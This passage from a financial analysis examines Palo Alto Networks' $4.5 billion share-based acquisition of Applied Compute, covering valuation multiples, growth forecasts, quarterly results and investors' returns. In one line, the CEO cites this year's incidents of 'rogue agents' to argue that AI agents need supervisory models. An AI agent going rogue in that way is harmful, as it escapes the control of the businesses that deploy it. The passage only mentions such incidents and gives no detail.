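The best-supported explanation is that the business grew after investors set the price. Annualized revenue was about $50 million when Open Source For You reported the talks at about $3 billion, and the anonymous page dates that revenue figure to August. By early November the startup was reporting a run rate of $100 million. According to Bipsiq, the number of business customers had also more than doubled since the April round. If the investors agreed their price on the August figures, Palo Alto Networks was paying 38.5 percent more for a company with twice the revenue.

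Revenue growth may not justify the higher price, because investors in a fast-growing startup pay for the growth they expect. If they expected revenue to double by November, their price already reflected the doubling. None of the coverage includes the forecasts they saw.

**Palo Alto Networks may have paid a premium for control.** The 38.5 percent rise is within the range of premiums that buyers often pay for listed companies, and Palo Alto Networks has plans that depend on control. According to Alspach, it expects Applied Compute to bring in more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by fiscal 2029. A company that believes this can pay well above the price of a minority stake and still expect a profit. However, neither company has described any part of the price as a control premium. The size of the rise doesn't prove there was one, because premiums for listed companies are measured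 against a current market price, while this rise is measured against a private price from late summer.

No rival bidder has surfaced in the coverage. The competition Arora described was among the nine providers that Palo Alto Networks evaluated as possible suppliers. That should have helped Palo Alto Networks negotiate, because it could threaten to go elsewhere. But the threat would have been less convincing if Arora really thought, as he told analysts, that "no other team matched their technical pedigree" in post-training open-weight models.

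Applied Compute had just raised $350 million and could have stayed independent. Having a good alternative to selling can raise a price much as a second bidder does. Investors were also paying high prices for similar companies. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* reports that Gimlet Labs, another AI infrastructure startup, raised $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its previous valuation in PitchBook, a database of private companies. Gimlet is one extreme case and doesn't establish a normal rate, but Applied Compute's founders could reasonably have expected a higher price in their next round.

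The two sets of talks probably overlapped, because otherwise Palo Alto Networks would have had to evaluate nine providers, choose one, inspect its business and agree a $4.5 billion contract in the 16 days after the round became public. However, the company knows how to move fast. The Information's *Inside Nikesh Arora’s Deals Hunt for Palo Alto Networks* describes a chief executive who has bought more than 40 companies in eight years and whose appetite for deals has grown over the past 18 months. No report gives the date of Palo Alto Networks' first approach.

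If the talks did overlap, the round may have set a minimum price. Venture investors often have the right to block a sale, and those who had just put in $350 million at a $3.25 billion valuation would probably have wanted a clear gain before accepting restricted stock a few weeks later. The purchase talks could also have begun first and helped the startup close its round, but no public evidence supports one order over the other.

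**The buyer's shares had become more valuable.** Palo Alto Networks' reference price of $337.16 a share was more than double what it had paid to buy back its own stock in late February. At that price, the extra $1.25 billion comes to about 3.7 million shares, or 0.4 percent of the enlarged company. An increase that diluted shareholders so little would have been easy to concede. But paying in shares saves money only if the market overvalues them. If $337.16 was a fair price, Palo Alto Networks is giving up as much value as if it paid $4.5 billion in cash. No reporting connects the price of the deal to the rise in the shares.

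More evidence on the negotiations may never appear. A listed company that sells itself normally sends its shareholders a document that describes the talks, including when they began and what other bidders offered. Neither company is likely to have to publish one for this deal, because Applied Compute is private and Palo Alto Networks is issuing too few shares to need a vote of its own shareholders.

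## Does Applied Compute's revenue support the price?

Applied Compute's current revenue does not support the price by itself. Palo Alto Networks is paying about 45 times the startup's annualized revenue run rate:

$4.5 billion ÷ $100 million = 45

That is more than twice the multiple Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay for Chronosphere a year earlier. The price makes sense only if Applied Compute's revenue grows very quickly, and Palo Alto Networks expects it to grow about tenfold by the middle of 2029.

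The multiple is approximate. Applied Compute announced only that its run rate had passed $100 million by early November, so the true multiple is probably a little lower. At $120 million, for example, it would be 37.5. The price could also change. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks Buying AI Startup for $4.5 Billion* that the $4.5 billion is "subject to adjustments". Depending on how the contract treats the $350 million from the November round, the multiple at a $100 million run rate could be as low as 41.5 or as high as 48.5.

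### What the run rate leaves out

A $100 million run rate requires only one month with $8.3 million of revenue. The value of that revenue depends on how long customers have committed to pay, how many there are and how much it costs to serve them. Neither company has published these figures, though Palo Alto Networks presumably saw them before signing.

Contract length matters because short projects can inflate a run rate. Applied Compute sells custom model-building and continuing use of its platform, AC2, but the revenue split is not public. AC2 opened to selected customers only in late August, so custom work may still bring in much of the revenue. Customers also keep their models' weights, so they could have another company run the finished model.

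The startup has publicly named only a handful of customers, including Microsoft, Nvidia and DoorDash. If one of them accounted for 40 percent of revenue, losing it would cut the run rate to $60 million, and the price would be 75 times that. Bipsiq reports that the number of business customers has more than doubled since April, which is encouraging, but Applied Compute could still depend on one or two large ones. Nvidia and Shopify are investors as well as customers, so their spending is weaker evidence of demand than spending by a company with no stake.

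The cost of computing is probably the most important unknown. Training and running AI models requires expensive chips. If Applied Compute rents them and bills customers for their use, part of its revenue goes to cloud providers. Mature software companies often keep 70 to 80 percent of revenue as gross profit, which is what remains after direct costs like these. At 80 percent, Applied Compute would have $80 million of gross profit a year, and the price would be about 56 times that. At 40 percent, the multiple would be about 113.

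### How the multiple compares

Chronosphere is a useful comparison because the buyer is the same. Palo Alto Networks agreed in November 2025 to pay $3.35 billion for Chronosphere, whose annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $160 million by the end of that September, according to CTech's *After $25B CyberArk deal, Palo Alto spends $3.35B on Chronosphere*. The business news site Verdict gives the same price and ARR. The price was nearly 21 times ARR, and at that multiple Applied Compute would have cost about $2.1 billion instead of $4.5 billion. The gap may be wider, because Applied Compute's revenue figure may include one-off work.

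Modal Labs, which provides cloud services for training and running AI models, is closer to Applied Compute's line of business. In October 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $15.75 billion. *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Modal's annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, which puts the valuation at a little under 16 times revenue.

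| Company | Price or valuation | Revenue measure | Multiple (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Compute, agreed sale, November 2026 | $4.5 billion | Run rate of about $100 million | 45 |
| Chronosphere, agreed sale, November 2025 | $3.35 billion | ARR of more than $160 million | 21 |
| Modal, funding round, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | Annualized revenue of more than $1 billion | 16 |
| Palo Alto Networks, at the deal's reference share price | $277 billion | Latest quarter's revenue times four, $13.8 billion | 20 |

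Growth doesn't explain the gap between Applied Compute's revenue multiple and Modal's, although investors usually pay a higher multiple for faster growth. Modal's annualized revenue more than tripled between its May and October rounds, or roughly 25 percent a month. Applied Compute's doubled from about $50 million in August to $100 million in early November, a similar or slightly faster pace. Modal also had several times as much revenue, and growth normally gets harder as a company gets bigger.

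Part of the gap could be a control premium, which Modal's minority investors had no reason to pay. Adding a 40 percent premium to Modal's multiple brings it to 22, which would value Applied Compute at $2.2 billion. On this comparison, the other $2.3 billion pays for things that current revenue doesn't measure, such as the research team or the sales that Palo Alto Networks expects to make with it. This is only a rough check, because Modal is one company and sells more raw computing and less research expertise than Applied Compute does.

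Applied Compute's most recent investors seem to have accepted an even higher multiple than Palo Alto Networks did. If they agreed to the $3.25 billion valuation when the run rate was about $50 million, they valued the company at 65 times revenue. This is limited reassurance about the price, because enthusiasm for AI companies may have inflated both prices.

### Can revenue reach $1 billion by fiscal 2029?

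Palo Alto Networks expects Applied Compute to contribute more than $1 billion of ARR by its fiscal 2029. That fiscal year ends on 31 July 2029, about 33 months after the startup announced its $100 million run rate. If the run rate is a fair stand-in for ARR, the business has to grow tenfold in that time:

(1,000 ÷ 100)^(12/33) = 2.31

Revenue has to grow by 131 percent a year, doubling roughly every ten months. If Palo Alto Networks meant the start of fiscal 2029, in August 2028, revenue would have only 21 months to grow and would have to increase by 273 percent a year.

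The startup's run rate recently doubled in about three months, which is much faster growth than the first of these rates. But going from $50 million to $100 million is far easier than going from $500 million to $1 billion. Growth will probably slow, so the business needs to grow faster than the required average in the early years. If revenue quadrupled to $400 million by November 2027, for example, it would then need to grow by about 69 percent a year.

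The first chance to check Applied Compute's growth could come soon after the deal closes. With steady growth, its run rate would be about $123 million at the start of February and $152 million at the end of April. A figure close to $100 million at that point would be a bad sign, but Palo Alto Networks may not publish a separate number for a business this small.

Sales of Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security platform, give some support to the forecast. Alspach reports that it reached nearly $170 million in ARR and more than 1,000 customers within five quarters of its launch, so the sales force can sell a new AI product quickly. But the target is ambitious, because Arora calls Prisma AIRS the fastest-growing product in the company's history, and its ARR is still far below $1 billion. Prisma AIRS customers pay about $170,000 a year on average. At that rate, Applied Compute would need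 almost 5,900 customers to reach $1 billion, or about 8 percent of Palo Alto Networks' customer base. It would need far fewer if they paid more, which seems likely for a service that trains and runs whole models.

If the forecast is right, Palo Alto Networks is paying 4.5 times Applied Compute's fiscal 2029 ARR. If Applied Compute reaches only half the target, the multiple is 9. Neither multiple looks high beside Chronosphere's or Modal's, but those were based on revenue the companies already had, while Applied Compute's is based on revenue nearly three years away.

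A fairer test uses the value of the business in July 2029. If Palo Alto Networks' shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year on the $4.5 billion, Applied Compute would have to be worth about $5.85 billion by then, after 33 months. The last column of the table gives the multiple of ARR that would produce that value.

| ARR in July 2029 | Yearly growth needed | Headline price as a multiple of that ARR | Multiple needed for a 10 percent return |
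|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 131% | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| $500 million | 80% | 9 | 11.7 |
| $250 million | 40% | 18 | 23.4 |

Reaching half the target could therefore be enough if investors in 2029 still pay about 12 times ARR for a business growing at that speed. That is plausible because Modal gets almost 16 times today, but multiples for AI companies could fall a long way before then. At a quarter of the target, the deal would almost certainly have been a poor one, because a business growing by 40 percent a year would need a higher multiple than Chronosphere got. The table also makes the deal look better than it is, because it leaves out any money that Palo Alto Networks puts into the business after closing, and a platform that trains and runs models may need a lot of it.

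Margins could matter as much as the revenue target. A business with $1 billion of ARR and a 40 percent gross margin has $400 million of gross profit, the same as one with $500 million of ARR and an 80 percent margin. If Palo Alto Networks hit its target by reselling large amounts of computing at little profit, the deal would be worth no more than if it had reached half the target at a higher margin.

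There is also some room for interpretation in what counts toward the target. If Palo Alto Networks sells the platform together with security products, it must decide how much of each contract to credit to Applied Compute. Revenue from running models tends to rise and fall with use, so it is hard to count in a measure of continuing contracts. None of the coverage explains how the company will handle either problem.

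### Arora's case for the deal

Arora's case rests mainly on what Palo Alto Networks could build with Applied Compute. The company first evaluated the startup as a prospective customer, and its threat intelligence team, Unit 42, assessed the platform's security before the company decided to buy Applied Compute, according to Chowdhary. The comparison of nine providers therefore began as a search for a supplier, which makes the result more credible, because a company choosing someone to help train its own models has good reason to judge technical quality carefully. But coming first among nine suppliers doesn't by itself justify buying Applied Compute rather than hiring it.

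Arora also justified the deal by arguing that AI agents need supervision, citing this year's incidents of rogue agents. Palo Alto Networks could pay a supplier to train supervisory models, but it would then depend on an outside company for what Arora considers the future of AI security.

The argument is reasonable, but Arora also expects every large company to use a mix of open-weight and closed models. Palo Alto Networks will not have trained the closed ones, so by his own reasoning it can't supervise them nearly as well. The more work customers give to closed models, the less this advantage is worth. Also, if the same team trains both the agent and its supervisor, a mistaken assumption about how the agent should behave could end up in both. Neither problem defeats the argument, but Palo Alto Networks has not yet published results showing how well its supervisory models work.

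His commercial argument is that businesses have decades of private records and internal know-how that they can't expose to public models, and have lacked a trusted partner to help them train and run their own models. Palo Alto Networks also claims that no large provider delivers open-weight models securely today. It plans to let customers run them in public clouds or in sovereign environments, which keep data within a country's borders. If the company is right about other providers, its existing security customers are a natural market because they already trust it with sensitive systems.

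The most striking number in Arora's case is the rise in open-weight models' share of token traffic, from under 5 percent to more than 60 percent. Dina traces it to the earnings call, but none of the coverage specifies which traffic was measured. It could be traffic across the whole market, on one platform that routes requests between models, from Palo Alto Networks' customers, or from the company's own internal use.

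The size of the change makes a narrow sample more likely. A rise from 5 to 60 percent in a year would mean that the ratio of open-weight to closed-model tokens grew more than 28-fold, from 1:19 to 1.5:1. A few heavy users switching models could cause that shift within a single company or platform, but across the whole market it would take an enormous and very fast move away from closed models.

Even if the figure covers the whole market, it measures use, not spending. Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run. If they cost $0.50 per million tokens and closed models cost $5, open-weight models with 60 percent of the tokens would get only 13 percent of the money. Many companies also use open-weight models exactly as they download them, so they don't need a post-training service. The traffic figure supports the view that interest in these models is growing, but it is weak evidence of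 how much customers will pay Applied Compute.

Arora's boldest claim is that the new business could "dwarf" cybersecurity, though he began with "If it works". The company's forecast is far more modest, since $1 billion from Applied Compute would equal about 7 percent of the roughly $14.5 billion of revenue it expects in fiscal 2027. If the business reached $1 billion in July 2029 and then doubled every year, it would match that fiscal 2027 figure in about mid-2033, when the security business would presumably be much larger too. The claim is best read as describing how large the market might become, and it does little to support a price of $4.5 billion today.

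### Doubts about the price

No named analyst criticizes the price in the coverage of the deal, and Palo Alto Networks' shares rose roughly 8 percent in late trading after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors approved, because the company also reported better results than Wall Street expected and raised its forecasts that day. The headline price is only about 1.6 percent of Palo Alto Networks' market value, so even if investors had thought Applied Compute was worthless, the loss would have been easy to miss in the rise.

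Palo Alto Networks' shares fell more than 3 percent in after-hours trading when it announced the Chronosphere purchase, even though it raised its forecasts the same day. CTech reports that analysts saw the price as a likely cause, along with the decision to announce another deal before completing the purchase of CyberArk. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to the Applied Compute deal. Its multiple is more than twice Chronosphere's, and Palo Alto Networks must also absorb Console, a platform for building AI agents' workflows, which it bought in September 2026.

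Palo Alto Networks justifies the price with its fiscal 2029 forecast. The forecast is relevant because paying 45 times revenue makes sense only if the business grows quickly, but it comes from the buyer, and the coverage doesn't break it down. It would be much easier to judge if it showed how many customers were expected to buy the platform and how much each would spend.

Competition could make the forecast harder to reach. Deutscher reports that Modal will spend part of its new funding on services for reinforcement learning and post-training, which are Applied Compute's specialty. Modal already has about ten times as much revenue and rents hardware from more than 20 cloud providers, so it can offer training to customers who already run their models on its systems. Arora replies that no other team matched Applied Compute's technical skill. That may well be true today, but it makes the price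 depend heavily on a small group of researchers whom other companies will try to hire.

The concern about margins is harder to answer. Palo Alto Networks forecasts an adjusted operating margin of 29.5 percent for fiscal 2027, secwatch.observer reports, but it is unclear whether that includes any costs from Applied Compute. The startup is too small to reduce the margin much at first. A loss of $200 million a year would lower it by about 1.4 percentage points over a full year, and by less in fiscal 2027 because the deal should close in the second half. The effect could grow with the business. If Applied Compute reaches $1 billion of ARR with the thin margins of a company that resells computing, it will lower the whole group's margin.

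Arora told the Wall Street Journal that the deal meant "venturing outside of cybersecurity", Dina reports. He again justifies it with the supervision argument, which would tie the new business back to security. That argument works for the supervisory models and for the researchers who will improve Palo Alto Networks' own products. It works less well for a customer such as DoorDash, which hired Applied Compute to produce better menus. Much of the startup's known work is of this kind. To keep selling it, Palo Alto Networks will have to compete with AI companies on the quality and cost of models, where its reputation in security counts for less.

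## What does Palo Alto's 39 percent revenue growth show?

More than half of the growth probably came from companies that Palo Alto Networks bought early in 2026. Without them, its revenue would have risen by roughly 18 percent. Applied Compute contributed nothing, because the quarter ended on 31 October, 18 days before the deal. Even if Palo Alto Networks had owned the startup all quarter, a $100 million run rate would have added at most $25 million, or 0.7 percent of revenue.

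### Revenue, profit and cash

SmartArena's *Palo Alto Networks zvýšila tržby o 39 % aj celoročný výhľad* (2026) gives revenue as $3.445 billion, which some reports round to $3.44 billion and others to $3.45 billion. The table uses figures from the company's results release, as given in AktienCheck's *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026). The percentage changes are calculated.

| Measure | Quarter to October 2026 | Year earlier | Change |
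|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,445 million | $2,474 million | +39% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1,059 million | $746 million | +42% |
| Operating profit under standard US rules | $96 million | $309 million | −69% |
| Net profit under standard US rules | $482 million | $334 million | +44% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $1.05 | $0.93 | +13% |
| Adjusted free cash flow | $1,937 million | $1,713 million | +13% |

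Adjusted operating profit rose while unadjusted operating profit fell, because the costs excluded from the adjusted figure more than doubled, from $437 million to $963 million. These costs typically include staff pay in shares and the gradual write-down of acquired technology and customer contracts. The acquisitions of CyberArk and Chronosphere probably account for much of the increase.

Net profit rose only because of a $457 million tax benefit, which the company describes as a one-time adjustment for a past transaction. Before tax, the company made about $25 million. AktienCheck advises investors to look at adjusted earnings and cash flow instead. Excluding the tax benefit is sensible, but pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders, and a company that keeps buying others will keep having acquisition costs.

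Adjusted earnings per share grew much more slowly than adjusted operating profit. After the CyberArk purchase, the company divides its profit among about 19 percent more shares, which alone would reduce a 42 percent rise in profit to a rise of about 19 percent per share. Interest income also fell after the company spent cash on acquisitions, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, fell from 69 percent of revenue to 56 percent, partly because of costs connected with CyberArk. Neither percentage is typical of a full year. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 July, free cash flow was 38 percent of revenue.

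The company also raised its forecasts for fiscal 2027:

| Forecast for fiscal 2027 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $14.1–14.2 billion | $14.52–14.57 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $4.16–4.19 | $4.26–4.30 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 29.5% | 29.5% |

Palo Alto Networks raised the midpoint of its full-year revenue forecast by $395 million and the midpoint of its earnings forecast by 10.5 cents a share. Part of the increase came from the October quarter, which beat the company's own forecast by about $140 million and 8 cents a share. The company therefore raised its forecast for the other three quarters by about $255 million of revenue but only 2.5 cents of earnings a share. Applied Compute's costs and the new shares could partly explain the small earnings increase, if the forecast includes them.

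### Growth with and without the acquisitions

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchases of Chronosphere and CyberArk on 29 January and 11 February 2026, so the year-earlier quarter includes neither. Palo Alto Networks gave a breakdown for the quarter to April 2026, when the two businesses brought in $388 million of its $3.0 billion revenue. Total revenue grew 31.1 percent that quarter, according to Barchart's *PANW Q1 Deep Dive*, which implies about $2.29 billion a year earlier. Without the acquisitions, growth was 14 percent:

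(3.00 − 0.388 − 2.29) ÷ 2.29 = 14%

Coverage of the October quarter doesn't include the same breakdown, but figures from Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) allow an estimate. The largest part is Idira, the new name for CyberArk's identity security business. Its revenue was $1.26 billion in fiscal 2026, up 21 percent, counting the months before the purchase. If it grew steadily through that year, its revenue was about $293 million in the quarter to October 2025. Alspach reports that Idira's revenue rose 23 percent in the latest quarter, which would bring it to about $360 million.

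| Acquired business | Basis for the estimate | Revenue, quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idira | $293 million a year earlier, plus 23% | $360 million |
| CyberArk's certificate management business | About $85 million between the purchase and 31 July | $46 million |
| Chronosphere | ARR of just over $500 million at the end of July, divided by four | $125 million |
| Total | | $531 million |

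Total revenue rose by $971 million, so the existing business added about $440 million:

(971 − 531) ÷ 2,474 = 17.8%

On this estimate, acquisitions accounted for 55 percent of the increase. The same method gives $388 million for the April quarter, which matches the company's figure. Such a close match is partly luck, but it suggests the method is roughly accurate.

Every $25 million of error in the estimate of acquired revenue changes the existing business's growth rate by one percentage point. Chronosphere's ARR probably rose during the quarter, and the Idira figure leaves out professional services, so acquired revenue may be higher than the estimate. But if the $85 million for certificate management covers a full year, the estimate is about $25 million too high. A range of 16 to 19 percent seems reasonable for growth in the existing business.

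The company's forecast points to a similar number. From February 2027, CyberArk and Chronosphere will be in both years' figures, apart from the first ten days of February for CyberArk. Taking the October quarter and the forecast of about $3.54 billion for the January quarter out of the full-year forecast leaves $7.56 billion for the half-year to July. Revenue in the same half of fiscal 2026 was about $6.41 billion:

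7.56 ÷ 6.41 = 1.18

Palo Alto Networks is thus forecasting growth of about 18 percent once the effect of the purchases has passed. This check is imperfect, because the acquired businesses are growing faster than the rest and the forecast might include some revenue from Applied Compute. But the forecast means the 39 percent rate will not last, even if business goes as well as the company expects.

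Growth of 18 percent is still good for a company of this size, and it seems to be an improvement on the 16 percent that Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported for the quarter to October 2025, before it owned either business. AI products directly explain only a little of the latest growth. The ARR of Prisma AIRS works out at about $42 million a quarter, which would account for less than 2 of the 18 percentage points even if all of it were new. AI may have helped more by increasing demand for the company's other security products, as Arora argues, but that effect is much harder to measure.

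The company also highlights its next-generation security ARR, which covers its newer, mostly subscription-based products. This rose 66 percent to $9.73 billion, and acquisitions again contributed much of the growth. For the April quarter, Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) puts growth at 60 percent, or 28 percent without CyberArk and Chronosphere. AktienCheck notes that the forecast for the full fiscal year is only 26 to 27 percent.

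### How the acquired businesses have done

The performance of CyberArk and Chronosphere after Palo Alto Networks bought them is more useful evidence for judging the Applied Compute deal. Chronosphere's annual recurring revenue more than doubled in about six months. Palo Alto's existing sales force seems to have helped, since XSIAM, the company's system for detecting and handling attacks, contributed to half of Chronosphere's new customers in the July quarter.

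However, Golechha told analysts that one customer, a big AI model company, had switched to Chronosphere from a competitor, adding at least $100 million of ARR in the July quarter. If ARR started near $250 million, that is up to two-fifths of the gain since the purchase. The share would be higher if the customer added well over $100 million. CyberArk's record is steadier, with growth at Idira rising from 21 percent in fiscal 2026 to 23 percent in the latest quarter.

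So Palo Alto Networks appears able to buy a business and keep it growing, which is encouraging for Applied Compute. But both earlier companies sold to IT and security departments that Palo Alto already knew well, so their success is weaker evidence of how it will do with customers like DoorDash.

### Why pay in shares?

Palo Alto Networks could probably have paid cash. It had $7.9 billion in cash and investments at the end of July, and its operations produced almost $2 billion more in the October quarter. Paying in stock was attractive partly because its shares had become expensive, so it needed fewer of them to reach $4.5 billion.

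| Date | Share price | Shares needed for $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Chronosphere deal | About $200 (estimate) | 22.5 million |
| Late February 2026, average buyback price | $147.69 | 30.5 million |
| 2 June 2026, before quarterly results | $300.01 | 15.0 million |
| June 2026, after the results | $287.87 | 15.6 million |
| November 2026, reference price for the deal | $337.16 | 13.3 million |

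Palo Alto's shares traded at about $200 when it announced the Chronosphere deal. They had ended 2024 at about $182, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Palo Alto Stock Fell Over 3% After Hours* reported that they were up 10 percent for the year at the time of the announcement. The reference price for Applied Compute is almost 70 percent higher than that $200.

Most of the rise in the share price since February came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit. In June the company raised its forecast of adjusted earnings for fiscal 2026 by 2.9 percent to $3.78 a share, according to Barchart's *Palo Alto Networks (NASDAQ:PANW) Exceeds Q1 CY2026 Expectations, Stock Soars*, so the earlier forecast was about $3.67. The February buyback price was 40 times that earlier forecast, and the reference price is 79 times the forecast for fiscal 2027. The share price more than doubled while forecast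 earnings rose only 17 percent, although the forecasts are for different years.

At such a high multiple, paying in stock reduces earnings per share less than paying in cash. Suppose Palo Alto Networks earns 4 percent interest on its cash and pays tax at 22 percent. Before counting any profit or loss from Applied Compute itself:

- Paying $4.5 billion in cash would cost about $140 million a year in lost interest after tax, and lower adjusted earnings per share by about 4 percent.
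- Issuing 13.35 million shares would lower them by about 1.6 percent.
- Issuing 30.5 million shares, at the February price, would lower them by about 3.5 percent, nearly as much as paying cash.

This comparison makes paying in stock look cheaper than it is. Unlike a one-time cash payment, the new shares give the sellers a lasting claim on the whole company's growth. If Palo Alto Networks' profits rise as quickly as its share price implies, that claim could become very valuable.

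Palo Alto's timing has worked well so far. In February it spent about $1 billion to buy back 6.8 million shares, and at the reference price the same number would cover $2.3 billion of the Applied Compute purchase. But a high share price can't be its only reason for using stock, because it also paid mostly in shares for CyberArk, which it agreed to buy before its share price rose. Shares also give Applied Compute's founders and researchers a stake in Palo Alto's success, at least until they sell.

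### What did the market reaction show?

Palo Alto's shares rose nearly 10 percent in regular trading on 18 November, before the company had announced anything. Palo Alto Networks (2026) released its results at 4:05 pm in New York, five minutes after the market closed. The Wall Street Journal reported the deal only minutes before the company confirmed it, so that report could have affected at most the very end of the session. Investors may have been expecting strong results, but none of the coverage establishes why the shares rose.

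The further rise of more than 8 percent came in late trading, when investors knew about both the results and the deal. At the reference price, Palo Alto Networks was worth about $277 billion, so an 8 percent rise would have added roughly $22 billion. For the deal alone to explain that, investors would have had to think Applied Compute was worth about $26.5 billion, almost six times its price. The results are more likely to be the main cause, because revenue was 4 percent above analysts' average forecast and the company's new full-year revenue forecast was almost 3 percent above theirs.

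Palo Alto announced the Chronosphere deal alongside its quarterly results, and reports differ on why the shares then fell. CTech pointed to the price of the deal, while Asianet Newsable blamed the company's full-year revenue forecast, which was no better than analysts expected. If Asianet Newsable is right, the market responded mainly to the forecasts both times, and neither reaction is much evidence of what investors thought of the acquisitions.

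Late trading is also an unreliable guide, because few people take part and the price can change quickly. Less than an hour after the November results, AktienCheck reported conflicting accounts of how the shares were moving. In June, Barchart reported that the stock was soaring after the results, but its later report gave a price 4 percent lower than before them.

The available reports do not give the share price after 18 November, so it is unknown whether the gain lasted into early December. A lower price by then would not necessarily mean that investors disliked the deal, because AI-related shares fell widely during the autumn. A better test of their reaction would be how Palo Alto Networks' shares performed against those of other large cybersecurity companies.

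## What did early investors gain, and how quickly?

On paper, investors who bought into Applied Compute in June 2025 have made about 33 times their money, and those who bought in October 2025 about 7.5 times. The November 2026 investors are up 25 or 38 percent. None of them has been able to collect, because the deal has not closed. These returns are calculated from the prices of the funding rounds, since no investor has published the size of its stake.

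### Returns by funding round

Applied Compute's value rose ninefold, from about $500 million in October 2025 to the $4.5 billion sale price. Investors who bought in October made less than nine times their money because the company sold new shares in two later rounds, which diluted existing owners.

Suppose an investor put in $5 million at a $500 million post-money valuation, bought nothing more, and lost 10 percent of their stake to dilution in each later round:

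1. The $5 million buys 1 percent of the company.
2. After the April 2026 round, the investor owns 0.9 percent.
3. After the November round, the investor owns 0.81 percent.
4. At $4.5 billion, that stake is worth $36.5 million, or 7.3 times the investment.

The terms of the actual rounds allow a closer estimate. On Applied Compute's figures, the new shares were 6.2 percent of the company in April. In November they were 10.8 percent, if $3.25 billion was post-money. The return is then slightly higher:

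9 × (1 − 0.062) × (1 − 0.108) = 7.5

The table applies the same method to every round.

| Round | Post-money valuation | Rise in company value | Share of stake left after dilution | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $100 million | 45 times | 73% | 33 times |
| October 2025 | $500 million | 9 times | 84% | 7.5 times |
| April 2026 | $1.3 billion | 3.5 times | 89% | 3.1 times |
| November 2026 | $3.25 billion | 1.4 times | 100% | 1.4 times |

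These figures assume that Palo Alto Networks pays the same amount for every share, that the headline price does not change, and that only the funding rounds diluted investors. The last assumption is generous, because startups often create extra shares for employees. If those shares diluted the October investors by another 5 percent, their return would be 7.2 times their investment.

Applied Compute did not disclose a valuation when it launched in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI researchers launch Applied Compute with $80M in funding* (2025). If the reported $500 million valuation was pre-money, the October investors paid more per share than if it was post-money, and have made about 6.7 times their money.

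On the same assumptions, the November investors' $350 million is now worth $485 million, a gain of $135 million, if the $3.25 billion valuation was post-money. If it was pre-money, their investment is worth $438 million, a gain of $88 million. If the number of Palo Alto Networks shares is fixed, a 20 percent fall in the share price would wipe out the smaller gain.

The early investors made far better returns than the later ones, but the rounds' payouts are closer in dollars. The June investors as a group would get about $560 million for the $17 million that Globes reports, and the November group would get about $485 million. All four groups together would get about $1.8 billion, leaving roughly $2.7 billion, or 60 percent of the price, for the founders, employees and any other shareholders. This rough division suggests that the founders and employees own more of the company than all its investors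 combined.

### Omri Casspi and Swish Ventures

In the only detailed report on an early investor's gain, Globes estimates that the sale could bring Swish Ventures "tens of millions of dollars in profit", but does not show how it reached that figure. Globes reports that Swish, a venture capital firm founded by former NBA player Omri Casspi, invested in Applied Compute early through its seed fund, a follow-on fund, and a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which pools investors' money for a single investment. How much Swish invested is undisclosed.

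The vehicles probably bought at very different prices. According to CTech's *Omri Casspi*, Casspi finished raising Swish's seed fund in December 2024 and planned to put $5 million to $7 million into each of about ten startups. Applied Compute did not exist yet, so the fund could have invested in either of the company's 2025 rounds.

An investment of $5 million seems more likely to have come in October than in June. *Scoop*, the Upstarts Media report on the June round (Konrad, 2025), names six backers, and Casspi is not among them. The whole round was only $17 million to $20 million, so $5 million would have been at least a quarter of it. By the end of October, Applied Compute's launch announcement listed Casspi among the company's investors. But Swish could also have made a smaller investment in June that Konrad's sources did not mention.

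Swish's follow-on fund, the Opportunity Fund, almost certainly paid more. Venture firms use such funds to buy more shares in companies they have already backed, so that later rounds dilute them less. Globes' *Omri Casspi closes $100m Swish Opportunity Fund* appeared in December 2025, after both of that year's rounds, and lists Applied Compute among the companies the fund was meant for. Casspi said the fund had come together within a few weeks, so its first chance to buy shares in a known round was probably April 2026, at a valuation of $1.3 billion. Bipsiq lists Swish among the November investors, so Swish may have invested some of the money at $3.25 billion.

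The timing of the SPV is unknown. Firms often set one up when they have the chance to buy a larger stake in a company than their funds can afford or their rules allow. Swish had done such deals before, and the same Globes report puts its "dedicated investments outside the funds" at about $100 million.

| Swish vehicle | Total size | Probable entry | Return before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed fund | $63 million | June or October 2025 | 33 or 7.5 times |
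| Opportunity Fund | $100 million | April or November 2026 | 3.1 or 1.4 times |
| SPV | Unknown | Unknown | Anywhere from 1.4 to 33 times |

Swish's usual investment sizes allow a rough check on the "tens of millions" estimate. If the seed fund invested $5 million in October 2025, it gained about $33 million. The Opportunity Fund planned investments of about $10 million, according to CTech's *Omri Casspi raises $100 million follow-on fund*. That amount would have gained $21 million if invested at the April price, or $4 million at the November price. Together, the two funds would have gained between $37 million and $54 million, not counting any gain from the SPV.

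The estimate is plausible but could easily be wrong. A $5 million investment in June 2025 would have gained about $160 million, while a few hundred thousand dollars invested in October would have gained a few million.

### Who receives Swish's gain?

Most of the profit should go to the people and institutions whose money Swish invested, although Globes calls it profit "for the firm". A venture firm usually charges its investors a yearly fee of around 2 percent and keeps about 20 percent of the profit as carried interest. Swish has not published its terms.

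The $5 million investment that grew to $36.5 million made a profit of $31.5 million, so a 20 percent carry would give the manager $6.3 million. The investors would get $30.2 million, or 6 times their money instead of 7.3, and yearly fees would lower that a little further.

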